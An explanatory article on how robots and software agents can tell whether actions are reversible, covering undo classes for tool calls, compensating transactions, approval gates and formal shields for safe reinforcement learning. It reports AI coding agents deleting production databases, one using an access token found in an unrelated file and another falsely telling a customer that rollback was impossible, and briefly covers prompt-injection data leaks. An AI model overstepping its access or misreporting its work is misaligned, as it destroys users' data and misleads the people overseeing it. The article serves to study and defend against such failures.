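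A controller may start a recovery that cannot succeed. *RESETTLE* (2026) describes a system that intervenes when a robot policy's sampled proposals disagree with one another. In several failures, the proposals were wrong but agreed, so the system did not intervene. In another failure, it did not free an arm caught in a drawer. *UniIntervene* (2026), which trains a robot to recover from its own errors, still relies on people for rare or unsafe failures.

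It is also harder to tell with a real robot whether it has returned to an earlier state. *Physical AI* (2026) gives the example of a gripper that slips while opening a vial. Moving the arm back to its earlier pose does not restore the earlier state, because the cap may have shifted and its threads may be partly undone. A record of only the arm's position would show this as a successful return.

*GUI-Reflection* (2025) uses 8,642 examples to train a phone-operating model to name the action that would undo the previous one. Another language model supplied the correct answers, so a good score measures agreement with that model rather than whether the undo would work. *Latent World Action Model for GUI Agents* (2026) instead trains a model to predict an action's consequences before taking it, which could help with payments and account deletions.

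### What the estimates can be used for

Any method that learns from experience can miss rare effects. If an action has an irreversible effect once in 10,000 uses, there is a 90% chance that 1,000 recorded uses contain no example of it. More data helps only if the agent encounters the conditions in which the effect occurs.

The agent's habits also distort the data. Grinsztajn and colleagues point out that if an agent always visits one place before another, the classifier may treat the move as irreversible even if going back is easy. They reduce this risk by using agents that are still learning and act partly at random. A finished controller in a factory no longer learns or acts at random, and its operators would not want it to experiment.

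Simulators can supply the missing failures. *Recova* (2026) develops recovery skills in a digital copy of the robot's surroundings because practising failures on hardware is slow and can damage objects. *RoboRecover* (2026) recreates failures by replaying recorded actions in a simulator. But a simulator can produce only failures that its physics allows, so any effect its builders left out will also be missing from the estimate.

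Learned estimates are most useful where mistakes do little harm, for example in guiding exploration in simulation or deciding when a robot should ask for help. Engineers can also use them to find risky actions that nobody has classified. In a safety layer, it is reasonable to use an estimate to add actions to a fixed list of blocked ones, although this will block some actions unnecessarily. Using it to remove an action from that list is much riskier, because the data may not contain the failure that put the action there.

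## How are the actions of software agents classed by whether they can be undone?

On Friday 24 April 2026, an AI coding agent deleted the main database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms to manage bookings and payments. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, by the company's founder, Jer Crane, describes what happened. The agent, the programming tool Cursor running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system meant for testing, when it ran into mismatched credentials. It tried to fix this by deleting a volume, the unit of storage that holds a database at Railway, the company's hosting provider. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to send Railway a single request, which deleted the volume in nine seconds.

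The deletion was irreversible because it was made through Railway's API, the interface that programs use. Someone who deleted a volume from the web dashboard had 48 hours to undo it, but a deletion through the API took effect at once and could not be undone, as Abdelwahab explains on Railway's behalf in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. When another customer lost a volume on 13 April, a Railway employee replied in the support thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026) that deletions through the API were permanent.

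The request also deleted the volume's backups, and the newest copy that Crane could restore was three months old. Crane had created the token to manage web domains and did not know that it also allowed deletions. Crane wrote that Railway offered no narrower tokens. Abdelwahab replied that it did, but conceded that the choice was not obvious to users. Aquino (2026) reports in *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business* that the volume also had the same name in staging and in production.

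Railway restored the data two days later, within 30 minutes of its chief executive contacting Crane, as Leib (2026) reports for ABC News in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*. Railway keeps its own off-site copies in case a data centre fails, and it has since added the 48-hour delay to the API. Crane could not have counted on the restoration. In another support thread, *Project deletion recovery / data restoration request*, Railway states in an automated reply that it does not restore data deleted by users. The restoration also did not undo all the effects of the deletion. On Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of who they were, and Crane spent the day helping to rebuild the bookings from payment histories and emails.

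Agents can misjudge reversibility in either direction. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. Vanlightly recounts how an agent from the company Replit deleted a customer's production database and then told the customer that a rollback was impossible. The customer tried one anyway and recovered the data. Such errors are a good reason to decide in advance which calls an agent can undo, instead of asking the agent at the time.

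### Five classes of recovery

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sorts tool calls into five classes by what recovery would take if the call succeeded as requested. Most of the examples below come from the paper's tests with Git, which records versions of files, and SQLite, a small database.

| Class | What recovery takes | Example | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing to undo | Viewing the changes selected for the next saved version | Act |
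| R1, restorable | The agent can restore the exact earlier state | Saving a version (a "commit") in Git | Act, then notify |
| R2, compensable | A known action reaches an acceptable equivalent at a limited cost | Creating a database table | Ask, or use an approved budget |
| R3, hard to recover | A person, an outside process or open-ended effort | Clearing the selection of changes for the next commit | Ask every time |
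| R4, irreversible | Nothing can recall or make good the effect | Sending a message to an outsider | Never act alone |

An agent can undo an action exactly only if three conditions hold. Someone must have recorded the full earlier state, either in a version history or in a copy made before the action. The agent must already have the authority to write that state back without anyone's help. Outsiders must not have seen, received or acted on the change.

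The PocketOS deletion met only the first condition. A copy existed, but neither the agent nor Crane could restore it, and by Saturday the rental firms were working without their records. In hindsight the deletion was R3, because people at Railway recovered the data. Classing it in advance from Railway's documentation would have given R4, which would have been the better label for a gate because the customer had no reason to expect Railway to recover the data.

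R2 allows some difference to remain after an action is undone. When an agent creates an SQLite table with automatically numbered rows, the database also creates a small internal table to keep count. Deleting the new table leaves the internal one in place but empty, which most users would not mind. The class also covers larger differences, such as a cancellation fee, as long as they have a known limit that the user accepts.

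### How reliable are the labels?

Waghmare and Sufi labelled 536 tools from 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to other software. They put 333 tools in R0, 31 in R1, 18 in R2, 39 in R3 and 115 in R4. An agent limited to R0 and R1 could use 364 of these tools, but only the 31 in R1 change anything. The labels are drafts made with AI assistance. Each reflects the broadest effect the tool can have, so some tools are classed higher than most of their calls would be.

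MCP already lets a tool's developer annotate the tool as read-only, destructive or "open-world", meaning that it deals with outside systems. Waghmare and Sufi translated these annotations into their classes. Read-only tools became R0, and open-world tools that were not read-only became R4. The remaining tools became R3 if they were destructive and R1 if they were not. No combination of annotations gives R2, because none of them indicates whether a later action could make up for the effect.

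The draft labels and the annotations could be compared for 481 tools, and they gave different classes to 118 of them, or about a quarter. The annotations gave a higher class to 85 tools and a lower one to 33. If a gate required approval from R2 upwards, switching from the draft labels to the annotations would add 41 tools to the approval list and remove 20. The draft labels put ten of those 20 in R4, while the annotations describe them as read-only. Some of these disagreements may be errors in the draft labels. But a developer can also annotate a tool wrongly or dishonestly, and the MCP specification warns against trusting annotations from an untrusted source.

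Sufi then reviewed 150 of the draft labels, mostly by approving batches of ratings that an AI had proposed, and left two tools unrated. Of the other 148 ratings, 75 matched the draft label, 67 were higher and six were lower. Agreement was good at the ends of the scale, with matching ratings for 28 of the 34 tools labelled R0 and 30 of the 34 labelled R4. But of the 31 tools labelled R1, Sufi rated one as R1 and the other 30 higher.

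These figures do not give an error rate, because a coauthor who approves an AI's suggestions is not an independent judge. The R1 result is still a concern because R1 changes are the only ones an agent may make without asking first. Some of the disagreement came from different assumptions about who can carry out the recovery and whether outsiders might see the change. For example, the draft labels ignore incidental notifications, so an edit that automatically emails a client can count as restorable even after the client has read the email.

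### When undoing erases someone else's work

The planning definitions of reversibility require a return to the earlier state, which is the right test if nobody else has changed anything. If a colleague has added something in the meantime, restoring that state exactly deletes the colleague's work.

Waghmare and Sufi tested this with small text files. An agent edited a file, a colleague sometimes edited it afterwards, and a program then tried to undo the agent's edit in one of three ways. Each result was the same for all four versions of the file.

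| After the agent's edit | Restore the saved copy | Restore only if nothing has changed since | Merge the versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further edits | Earlier file restored | Earlier file restored | Earlier file restored |
| Colleague edits another paragraph | Colleague's work lost | No undo; both edits stay | Agent's edit removed, colleague's kept |
| Colleague edits the same line | Colleague's work lost | No undo; colleague's work kept | No undo; colleague's work kept |

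The same thing happened in Git and SQLite. In the Git test, the agent made a commit and a contributor then added another. An undo command that drops the latest commit removed the contributor's commit from the branch and left the agent's in place, although the contributor's file stayed on disk. In the SQLite test, the agent created a table and someone else added a row to it. Deleting the table returned the database to exactly its starting state but destroyed the row. A check for later changes prevented both losses by blocking the undo, which leaves a person to fix the agent's mistake.

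An undo that restores only the row the agent changed can sometimes work better. The test program saved a database row's old value before changing it, and later restored that value only if the row still contained what the agent had written. This worked even when someone had edited another row in the meantime, and it did nothing if someone had edited the same row. The tests ran these edits one after another, so they don't show what happens if someone saves a change while the undo is running.

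The Git tests also exposed a mistake in the draft labels. The draft classed saving a commit as R1 because a standard command reverses it. But when the commit completed a merge of two lines of work, that command restored the files but not the markers Git uses to track an unfinished merge. The R1 label therefore needs a condition that the commit does not complete a merge.

### Arguments, surroundings and history

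The same tool can be harmless or destructive depending on the arguments the agent passes to it. A tool that accepts any database command can count the rows in a table or delete them all. Waghmare and Sufi first give each tool the class of its broadest effect, then write rules that lower the class for narrow, recognised kinds of call, such as running a file editor in preview mode. A call that matches no rule keeps the higher class. An unlabelled tool is R4 unless it has annotations from a trusted source.

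Rules for classing actions by whether they can be undone are easy to get wrong. For example, database commands that begin with SELECT normally only read data, but they can call functions that change it. The program that applies the rules gave the expected class in all 738 checks, but the expected classes came from the rules themselves, so the checks could not reveal a wrong rule.

Sometimes a rule needs information that is not in the arguments. Cursor gives the example of a command that runs a script, whose safety depends on what the script contains, so Cursor's reviewing model can read the file before deciding. At PocketOS, the argument was a volume's identifier, and a gate would have needed to look up whether that volume belonged to staging or production.

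Whether an action can be undone also depends on the software the agent is using. Waghmare and Sufi closed browser tabs that contained unsaved text and then reopened them. Text in a simple form came back in the versions of Chromium and Firefox they tested but not in Safari. Text in a more elaborate editor was lost in all three browsers. Classing "close tab" as always reversible or always irreversible would therefore be wrong in some of these cases.

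An agent's earlier actions can also change the class of a call. Fetching a web page usually counts as R0, but an agent that has just read a private file could put the file's contents into the web address and so send them to an outsider. Waghmare and Sufi's program tracks each session. Once the agent has read any data, the program treats every call that could send data out as R4 unless the destination is on an approved list.

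The session rule was tested on 2,158 recorded test runs of agents based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, some of which contained hidden instructions from a simulated attacker. In 29 runs, the attack succeeded and the action responsible could be identified. The session rule would have required approval before all 29 actions, compared with 18 for a simpler rule that requires approval before every write. All 11 extra cases came from treating web fetches as possible leaks. The recordings cannot show whether a person would have refused approval.

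Over the 1,209 runs without an attack, the session rule would have triggered 1,904 requests for approval, only nine more than the simpler rule. Both rules interrupt often. Under the session rule, only 119 of the 770 harmless runs in which the agent completed its task would have finished without a request.

### Compensating transactions

Database designers faced a similar problem long before software agents. A database transaction is a group of changes that takes effect completely or not at all. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) explains that this approach works badly for long-running business processes. In 1987 Garcia-Molina and Salem proposed *sagas*, which split a long transaction into short ones and pair each with a compensating transaction that can undo its effects. For a trip, a program might book a flight, then a hotel, then a car. If no car is available, it cancels the hotel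 and then the flight. Any cancellation fees remain, so compensation may not fully restore the traveller's original position.

*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) uses this idea to sort agent actions into four classes: idempotent (reading a file), reversible (creating a file, which the agent can delete), compensable (booking a ticket, which the agent can cancel for a fee) and irreversible (settling a payment). The name "idempotent" is slightly misleading, because it normally describes any action that has the same effect whether it runs once or twice, such as deleting a file. The paper uses it only for actions that change nothing, the equivalent of R0.

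The two schemes class email differently. Zhai and colleagues class a sent email as compensable because the agent can send a correction. Waghmare and Sufi class a message meant for an outsider as R4 because nobody can make the recipient forget it. The right class seems to depend on what was wrong with the email, since a correction is enough for a mistaken meeting time but not for a leaked password. A gate that cannot distinguish these cases has to use the stricter class.

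Zhai and colleagues also tested how well agents recover when a user changes a request mid-task. In their simulated tasks, the change always conflicted with something the agent had just done, such as sending a proposal for an indoor dinner when the user now wanted a barbecue. Their method returns to the earliest conflicting action, compensates for it and continues from there. With the model DeepSeek-V3, the method discarded an average of 0.78 completed steps per run, compared with 11.41 for starting again, and the two approaches scored about the same for quality (3.07 and 3.17 out of 5). With Claude Haiku 4.5, the method scored 2.07, no better than ignoring the change, so discarding fewer steps is of limited use if the agent cannot then make a good new plan.

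In ordinary sagas a programmer writes the compensating steps in advance, but an agent chooses its steps as it goes. *SagaLLM* (2025) describes a system for groups of language-model agents. The system saves each step's inputs, outputs and context, and records which steps depend on which. If something fails, it uses these records to run the compensating steps in a suitable order. According to *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)*, SagaLLM relies on a language model to find the compensating action and fill in its inputs, so an error by the model could make the damage worse. A fixed table that pairs each tool with its compensating tool avoids the risk of choosing the wrong action, but not the risk of filling in the wrong inputs, and someone has to write the table.

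An agent's memory is data, so a program can always restore it from a snapshot, but doing so leaves the outside world unchanged. An agent restored to the moment before it made a payment has no memory of the payment and may make it again. *Agent libOS* (2026) describes one established remedy, which is to give every request a permanent identifier and keep a lasting record of completed requests so that the receiving system can ignore repeats. Its review of such systems concludes that local transactions and logs are not enough to protect anything outside the system that keeps them.

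Few working systems can do all this. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) requires a compensating action for every change an agent makes to an outside system, but acknowledges that current software falls furthest short of its design on rollback. Rollback is even harder when several agents work at once, because compensating for one agent's actions may interfere with what the others have done since.

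Changing the tool can be simpler than compensating for its effects. Railway's 48-hour delay lets the customer cancel a deletion that would otherwise be permanent, whichever model requested it, but only if someone notices in time.

### How often do agents take irreversible actions?

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives the best available figure for how often agents take irreversible actions. It examined 998,481 tool calls that customers' agents made through the company's API in late 2025 and early 2026. About 0.8% of the calls appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Of all the calls, about 80% came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way.

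These figures are estimates from Claude, the language model Anthropic used to classify the calls. For privacy reasons, Anthropic's researchers could not inspect the underlying data. In checks on other data, Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, so the true share is probably lower than 73%. Claude also could not tell real actions from tests. The sample counts calls instead of tasks, which gives extra weight to long coding sessions with many small edits.

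The 0.8% figure is far below the 21% of tools that Waghmare and Sufi put in R4, partly because agents use some tools much more than others. A coding agent may read hundreds of files for every message it sends. Zhai and colleagues overlook this when they measure a task's reversibility by the share of its tools that are harmless or reversible. They infer that if a quarter of the tools are neither, at least a quarter of the agent's actions will be hard or impossible to undo, but this follows only if the agent uses those tools at least as often as the others.

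Even if few calls are irreversible, many tasks can include one. If each call independently had a 0.8% chance of being irreversible, an agent that made 100 calls would have a 55% chance of making at least one irreversible call. Irreversible calls probably cluster in certain jobs, so many agents would make none and a few would make them often.

The share also depends on the kind of work. Nearly half of the calls in Anthropic's sample were for software engineering, where version histories make many changes easy to undo. In Waghmare and Sufi's recordings of simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telephone company, about 22% of the agents' calls fell into R2 or above and would have needed approval. That group is broader than Anthropic's because it includes refunds and other compensable actions.

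## How does a shield work out which actions are safe?

A shield checks whether an action keeps the system inside the safe set, which engineers work out from a model of the system. Reversibility is only part of the reason to allow or block an action.

The idea is older than its use with learned controllers. In 1987 Ramadge and Wonham described supervisory control, in which a high-level controller disables some actions of a lower-level one. Bloem and colleagues introduced shields in 2015 for reactive systems, which respond continuously to inputs from their surroundings. In 2018 Alshiekh and colleagues applied shields to reinforcement learning.

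### Treating the environment as an opponent

The strictest kind of shield guarantees that the system never enters an unsafe state, provided the model is right. The algorithm that computes the shield ignores how likely each outcome is and treats the environment as an opponent that always picks the worst one. Game theorists call this a safety game.

1. Mark every unsafe state.
2. Find each unmarked state where, whatever the controller does, the opponent can force the system into a marked state. Mark these states too.
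3. Repeat step 2 until it marks nothing new.
4. In each unmarked state, allow only the actions whose possible outcomes are all unmarked.

*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of a delivery drone that the wind can push off course to the northeast, so flying north from 3A ends in 3B or 4B, and flying east ends in 4A or 4B. To simplify the example, suppose that a building fills cells 5A to 5D, the drone can fly only north or east, and it is out of danger once it reaches row E. The numbers show the pass in which the algorithm marks each dangerous cell.

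| Row | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 | Column 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E (north) | safe | safe | safe | safe | safe |
| D | safe | safe | safe | safe | building |
| C | safe | safe | safe | 1 | building |
| B | safe | safe | 2 | 1 | building |
| A (south) | safe | 3 | 2 | 1 | building |

The first pass marks 4A, 4B and 4C, because the wind can blow the drone into the building whichever way it flies. Cell 4D stays unmarked, since flying north from there leads to 4E or 5E. The second pass marks 3A and 3B, because from there the wind can force the drone into column 4 beside the building. The third pass marks 2A, and the fourth marks no new cells.

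The constraint set contains the 21 cells without a building, but the safe set contains only 15 of them. In 1A the shield lets the drone fly north but not east, because flying east could take it to 2A. A drone in 2A is still three cells from the building, but if it keeps flying north and the wind diverts it every time, it passes through 3B and 4C and crashes at 5D.

The running time grows linearly with the number of states and transitions in the model. The resulting shield is also as permissive as an absolute shield can be. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) explain in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* that such a shield never blocks a controller that would have obeyed the rule without it.

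Some rules depend on what happened earlier, such as "after a low-battery warning, the next action must be to land". *Formal Methods for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Goodall, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) handles these by adding an automaton, a machine with a few internal states that record the relevant history. The automaton for the battery rule would need three states: no warning outstanding, warning just received, and rule broken. Each state of the combined model pairs a state of the environment with a state of the automaton. Every pair containing "rule broken" counts as unsafe, and the same marking algorithm then applies.

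### Allowing a small risk

An absolute shield treats likely and unlikely accidents the same. Suppose the wind diverts the drone 5% of the time. A drone flying north from 2A hits the building only if the wind diverts it three times in a row, a 1 in 8,000 chance. From 4A, even the safest route has about a 1 in 7 chance of a crash. The absolute shield marks both cells as dangerous. If every state carries some risk of an accident, however small, no absolute shield exists.

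A probabilistic shield instead uses the lowest achievable risk. Let x(s, h) be the lowest probability, over all possible policies, of reaching an unsafe state from s within h steps. It is 1 if s is unsafe, and x(s, 0) is 0 for every other state. Otherwise,

x(s, h) = minₐ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) · x(s′, h − 1),

where P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′. The sum gives the risk of one action, assuming that the controller acts as safely as possible afterwards. The shield allows the action if this risk is at most a threshold ε.

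Flying north from 4C carries a risk of 0.95 × 0 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.05. Flying north from 4B carries a risk of 0.95 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.0975, because the drone will probably reach 4C and still has to pass the last part of the building. The table shows the results for five cells, with a horizon long enough for the drone to pass the building.

| Cell | Risk of flying north | Risk of flying east |
|---|---|---|
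| 2A | 0.01% | 0.70% |
| 3A | 0.73% | 14.0% |
| 3C | 0% | 4.75% |
| 4A | 14.3% | 100% |
| 4C | 5% | 100% |

With ε = 0.03, the shield allows both directions from 2A, only north from 3A and 3C, and neither direction from 4A or 4C. Raising ε to 0.05 also allows east from 3C and north from 4C. A drone that ends up in a cell with no allowed action needs a fallback. Könighofer and colleagues suggest a fixed action, such as braking or landing, or whichever action carries the least risk.

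An event with a small chance of happening at every step will almost certainly happen eventually, so without a finite horizon h, a probabilistic shield could become almost as strict as an absolute one. Engineers can set h to the length of the mission or the life of the battery.

### When small risks add up

A risk threshold on each action does not limit the total risk. Moldovan and Abbeel made this argument about moves that might cut off a robot's way home. Suppose a drone makes four moves and its total risk of crashing must stay below 10%. Each time, it can choose a safe move or one with a 6% risk of crashing. The shield calculates that the drone could take the risky move once and fly safely afterwards, so it allows the risky move. If the drone survives, the same calculation gives 6% again, so the shield allows the risky move again. A drone that takes the risky move all four times has a 1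 − 0.94⁴ = 21.9% chance of crashing.

Könighofer and colleagues discuss a similar example and accept the weakness. They consider two stricter rules. The first allows the risky move only if the drone has not already taken it, but shields that keep a record of past risks tend to be overcautious and hard to compute. The second forbids the move altogether, but in other environments a rule that strict can block every action even when a safe policy exists.

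Heck and colleagues proved that no shield can solve this problem perfectly. Their argument is essentially about an agent that a coin toss sends into one of two rooms, each with a safe door and a fatal one. The agent's probability of dying must not exceed 50%. An agent that would take the fatal door in only one room, whichever it is, stays within the limit, but one that would take it in both always dies.

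The shield has information only about the room the agent is in, not about what the agent would have done in the other. Allowing the fatal door in both rooms breaks the limit, but blocking it in either room interferes with an agent that was within the limit. Any shield that guarantees the limit must therefore block some acceptable behaviour.

How much a shield blocks depends on what its designers assume about the paths the agent did not take. In Heck and colleagues' experiments, shields built on worst-case assumptions allowed the same actions as an absolute shield. Shields built on best-case assumptions blocked only a few clearly dangerous actions and gave a weaker guarantee. Heck and colleagues also built shields step by step from records of what an agent had done. These shields kept the strict guarantee and blocked much less, but a permissive one could require many records.

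### Adding a risk budget to the state

Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, limit the total risk by making it part of the state. Each state s comes with a safety level q, the highest probability of an accident that the agent may still run. At the start, q equals the overall limit p. At each step the agent chooses an action a and also a new safety level α(s′) for every state that might come next. The shield enforces two conditions:

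- Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) · α(s′) ≤ q, so the new levels, weighted by their probabilities, fit within the current one.
- α(s′) ≥ β(s′), where β(s′) is an upper bound on the lowest risk achievable from s′, so the agent cannot promise more safety than is possible.

In the example with the 6% move, q starts at 0.10. A crash has a safety level of 1 because the accident has happened. If the agent takes the risky move, the safety level α assigned to surviving must satisfy 0.06 × 1 + 0.94 × α ≤ 0.10, so α is at most 0.0426. This is less than 0.06, so the agent cannot take the risky move again with certainty. It can still take the move at random with probability 71%, which brings the total risk to 10%.

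The method also works for the two rooms, because the agent has to divide its risk between them before the coin toss. The paper proves that every policy that bases its decisions on the current state and safety level keeps the total risk within p. The best such policy also earns as much reward as any safe policy can, provided that β is exact. Goodall and colleagues describe a simpler method that fixes a shrinking series of limits in advance, such as 5%, 2.5% and 1.25%, which never add up to more than 10%. Under those limits, the agent could never take the 6% move.

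The standard method for computing β starts from zero and repeats the recursion until the values settle, so stopping early underestimates the risk. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use a method that also calculates an upper bound, so that any error overestimates the risk.

In all six simulated test environments, the shield kept the agent within its limit on total risk throughout training. The limits ranged from 0.1% to 5%. Two common methods that only train the agent to respect a limit also seemed to learn the constraint, but neither earned a good reward in every environment. The shielded agent usually learned slightly more slowly than an agent with no safety limit. It learned much more slowly when it had to find a bridge or a detour round lava, because the unrestricted agent could go straight across.

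All of this requires the true transition probabilities. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) is for environments where engineers know which transitions are possible but not how likely they are. It estimates the probabilities during training and updates the shield and the policy together. *ProSh* (2025) uses no model of the environment and instead trains a neural network to estimate the risk. Its guarantee therefore depends on the network's accuracy, which is hardest to ensure early in training. Its theory also covers only deterministic environments.

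### Allowed-action lists and replacement

A shield can act before or after the controller chooses an action. A *pre-shield* gives the controller a list of allowed actions to choose from. A *post-shield* lets the controller choose freely and replaces the choice if it is unsafe.

A pre-shield leaves the final choice to the learner, and it is easy to add to some standard learning algorithms because they have versions that accept a list of forbidden actions. A post-shield works with any algorithm because it operates outside the algorithm, but Könighofer and colleagues warn that it can disrupt learning. Replacing actions may slow the agent's exploration, and it can also lead the agent to credit a reward to the wrong action. If the drone chooses east, but the shield sends it north and it then reaches its goal, a simple learning program will credit the reward to flying east. The researchers recommend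 crediting the action that the shield carried out, and choosing a replacement that is close to the agent's original choice or is the agent's next-ranked action.

Despite these warnings, replacement performed better than allowed-action lists in the benchmark tests of *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022), and better than moving an unsafe command to a nearby safe one. The survey suggests that agents given a list might learn better if they also received information about how much the list had restricted them. It calls for more research on why the methods differ, so the ranking may not hold for other tasks.

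A fixed shield should not stop a learning algorithm from converging to a policy. The shield and the environment together form another Markov decision process, so an algorithm that converges in such processes will also converge with the shield in place. This argument does not hold if the shield's rules change during training.

### What drones learned behind a shield

Könighofer and colleagues tested pre-shields in two simulated delivery tasks. In one, a second drone flew among the buildings, and the absolute shield assumed that this drone was trying to cause a collision. Avoiding the second drone was the hardest part of the task, and the shield handled it for the agent. The shielded agent never crashed and learned the task in a fraction of the time that an unshielded agent needed. The unshielded agent eventually learned to avoid collisions and earned a similar reward, but only after many crashes.

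In the other task, wind displaced the drone 5% of the time, in a direction that varied from cell to cell. The researchers used a horizon of 20 steps and compared shields with thresholds of 0.00, 0.03 and 0.05 against using no shield.

| Shield | Route learned |
|---|---|
| None | Shortest and narrowest path, with a fairly high risk of a crash |
| ε = 0.05 or 0.03 | Between the buildings, but slightly further from the walls |
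| ε = 0.00 | Longest path, all the way round the building |

In this task, lower thresholds led to fewer crashes during training. But the agents with moderate thresholds (ε = 0.03 and 0.05) learned faster and received more reward than either the unshielded agent or the one allowed no risk. The strictest shield made the drone take a detour that reduced its reward.

Shields can also slow learning, since experience of unsafe states can help an agent learn about its task. They prevent crashes but do not show the agent where the goal is.

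### When part of the state is hidden

The shields described so far have complete information about the state. But a robot with limited sensors may not know exactly where it is or where other robots are. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, Carr, Jansen and colleagues (2023) built shields for this case that keep a list of every state the system could be in, given its past actions and observations.

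Suppose the drone could be in either 1B or 2B of the worked grid. Flying east is safe from 1B but not from 2B, because from there it could lead to 3B. The absolute shield must therefore block east until an observation rules out 2B. Flying north is safe from both cells, so the shield allows it. In one of Carr and colleagues' environments, the agent had to avoid a moving robot that it could not always locate. When the shield blocked two directions, the agent scanned to narrow down the robot's possible positions.

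These shields need a model of which transitions are possible, but the model doesn't have to include their probabilities. If the only aim is to avoid unsafe states, the model may include transitions that never happen, which only make the shield more restrictive. Leaving out a real transition breaks the guarantee.

Carr and colleagues trained agents in six small environments and recorded how many episodes ended in a violation. In some runs they removed the shield after 1,000 of the 5,000 training episodes, either all at once or by applying it with a probability that gradually fell to zero. The table shows averages over the six environments.

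| Use of the shield | Violations during training | Violations after training |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Always | 0 | 0 |
| Switched off suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Removed gradually | 27 | 5 |

An agent that has always had a shield has no reason to learn which actions the shield blocks. If the shield is removed all at once, the agent has to learn this from its own accidents. Removing it gradually exposes the agent to some of the penalties while the shield still prevents most accidents. Even so, the agent did not become completely safe, so removing the shield makes sense only if occasional violations are tolerable.

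The effect of shielding on performance varied by environment. In an environment with obstacles, an agent that moved at random crashed after about 12 steps without a shield, but reached its goal after about 47 steps with one. In the environment with the moving robot, the shield rarely restricted the agent and barely improved its reward. A shielded agent that moved at random reached the goal there only 8% of the time.

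### The cost of a large model

The marking algorithm is fast for each state, but the number of states grows exponentially with the number of variables. One drone on a 10 × 10 grid has 100 possible positions, two drones have 10,000 combinations, and four have 100 million. Software agents have the same problem. Baheri and Wei described an agent's situation with a few yes-or-no facts, but 20 such facts would give about a million states.

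The main remedy is to model only what affects safety. The drone's shield can ignore the delivery address, for example. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues did this for a version of the game Pac-Man, in which the player collects coins and avoids a ghost. Each coin is either present or gone, which doubles the number of states, so 30 coins would multiply it by about a billion. Coins do not affect whether the ghost catches the player, so the researchers left them out of the safety model, but the learning agent still received information about them.

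Even without the coins, the model had more than 100,000 states, the most in any of their tests. Könighofer and colleagues write that current shields can handle billions of states, but the paper they cite for this dates from 2020. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues point out that the method in that paper assesses risk without guaranteeing a limit on the total risk. The two figures therefore apply to different guarantees, and both are far too small to cover every detail of a city street.

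When part of the state is hidden, the shield has to consider sets of possible states, and there are far more of these sets than states. *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) reduces the computing time by splitting the model into connected parts and computing their shields in parallel.

### Running the shield only where it is needed

On a small grid, the finished shield is a table of allowed actions that a program can look up almost instantly. With continuous inputs, such as exact positions and distances, the shield may have to check a set of logical formulas before every action. Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024) measured the resulting slowdown with 1,000 formulas in *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning*. In a simple navigation task, the shield prevented every collision but made the computation 31 to 40 times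 slower. Most of the checking had no effect, since the shield changed only 5% to 11% of the actions.

They therefore looked for situations in which the network was safe on its own. Their method divides the possible inputs into regions and uses random samples to estimate which regions are safe. They then use a verification program to try to prove that the network never chooses an unsafe action in those regions. The method groups the remaining regions, and the shield runs only when the current input falls in one of them. Grouping may include some safe inputs by mistake, which adds running time but does not weaken the guarantee.

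In the navigation task, the shield now ran for 29% to 45% of the steps, and the slowdown fell to between 13 and 22 times. In a second task, in which a robot moved through an unknown space, the slowdown fell from about 4.5 times to between 1.5 and 3.6 times. The researchers skipped the formal proof there to save time, so that task's result is based on the estimates from random samples.

The experiment also shows why good test results cannot replace the shield. Corsi and colleagues trained more than 250 networks for the navigation task and chose the five best. None had a collision in 100 random trials, but the verification program found inputs that made each of the five act unsafely.

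Unlike an ordinary shield, the verified regions apply only to one particular network, so each new version needs another proof. Verifying each of the small networks in the navigation task took about two hours on a computing cluster. Corsi and colleagues note that it is unclear how to verify a large language model at all.

### Several controllers at once

When several controllers share an environment, one shield for the whole group has to consider every combination of their states and communicate constantly with all of them. Giving each controller its own shield avoids both problems, but a controller may be unable to guarantee its own safety if the others can do anything.

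*Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling, 2024) gives the example of ten cars driving in a line. The distance between neighbouring cars must stay above zero and below 200 metres. Each shield receives its car's speed, the speed of the car in front and the distance between them. Even if each car is responsible only for the gap in front of it, no safe shield exists for most of the cars, because the car behind might hit them. A collision stops both cars, and a stopped car can no longer control its distance from the car in front.

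Each shield can assume that the car behind will not cause a collision, because that car's own shield prevents it. The rearmost car has no car behind it, so its shield doesn't need this assumption, and the proof can start there and work toward the front of the line. Human drivers reason similarly when they watch the road ahead and trust the driver behind to brake.

Ten speeds and nine distances make 19 variables. If each had 20 possible values, a single shield would have to cover about 5 × 10²⁴ states, compared with 8,000 for a shield that uses three variables. Across Brorholt and colleagues' case studies, splitting the shield reduced the computing time from hours to seconds, and the cars did not need to communicate while driving.

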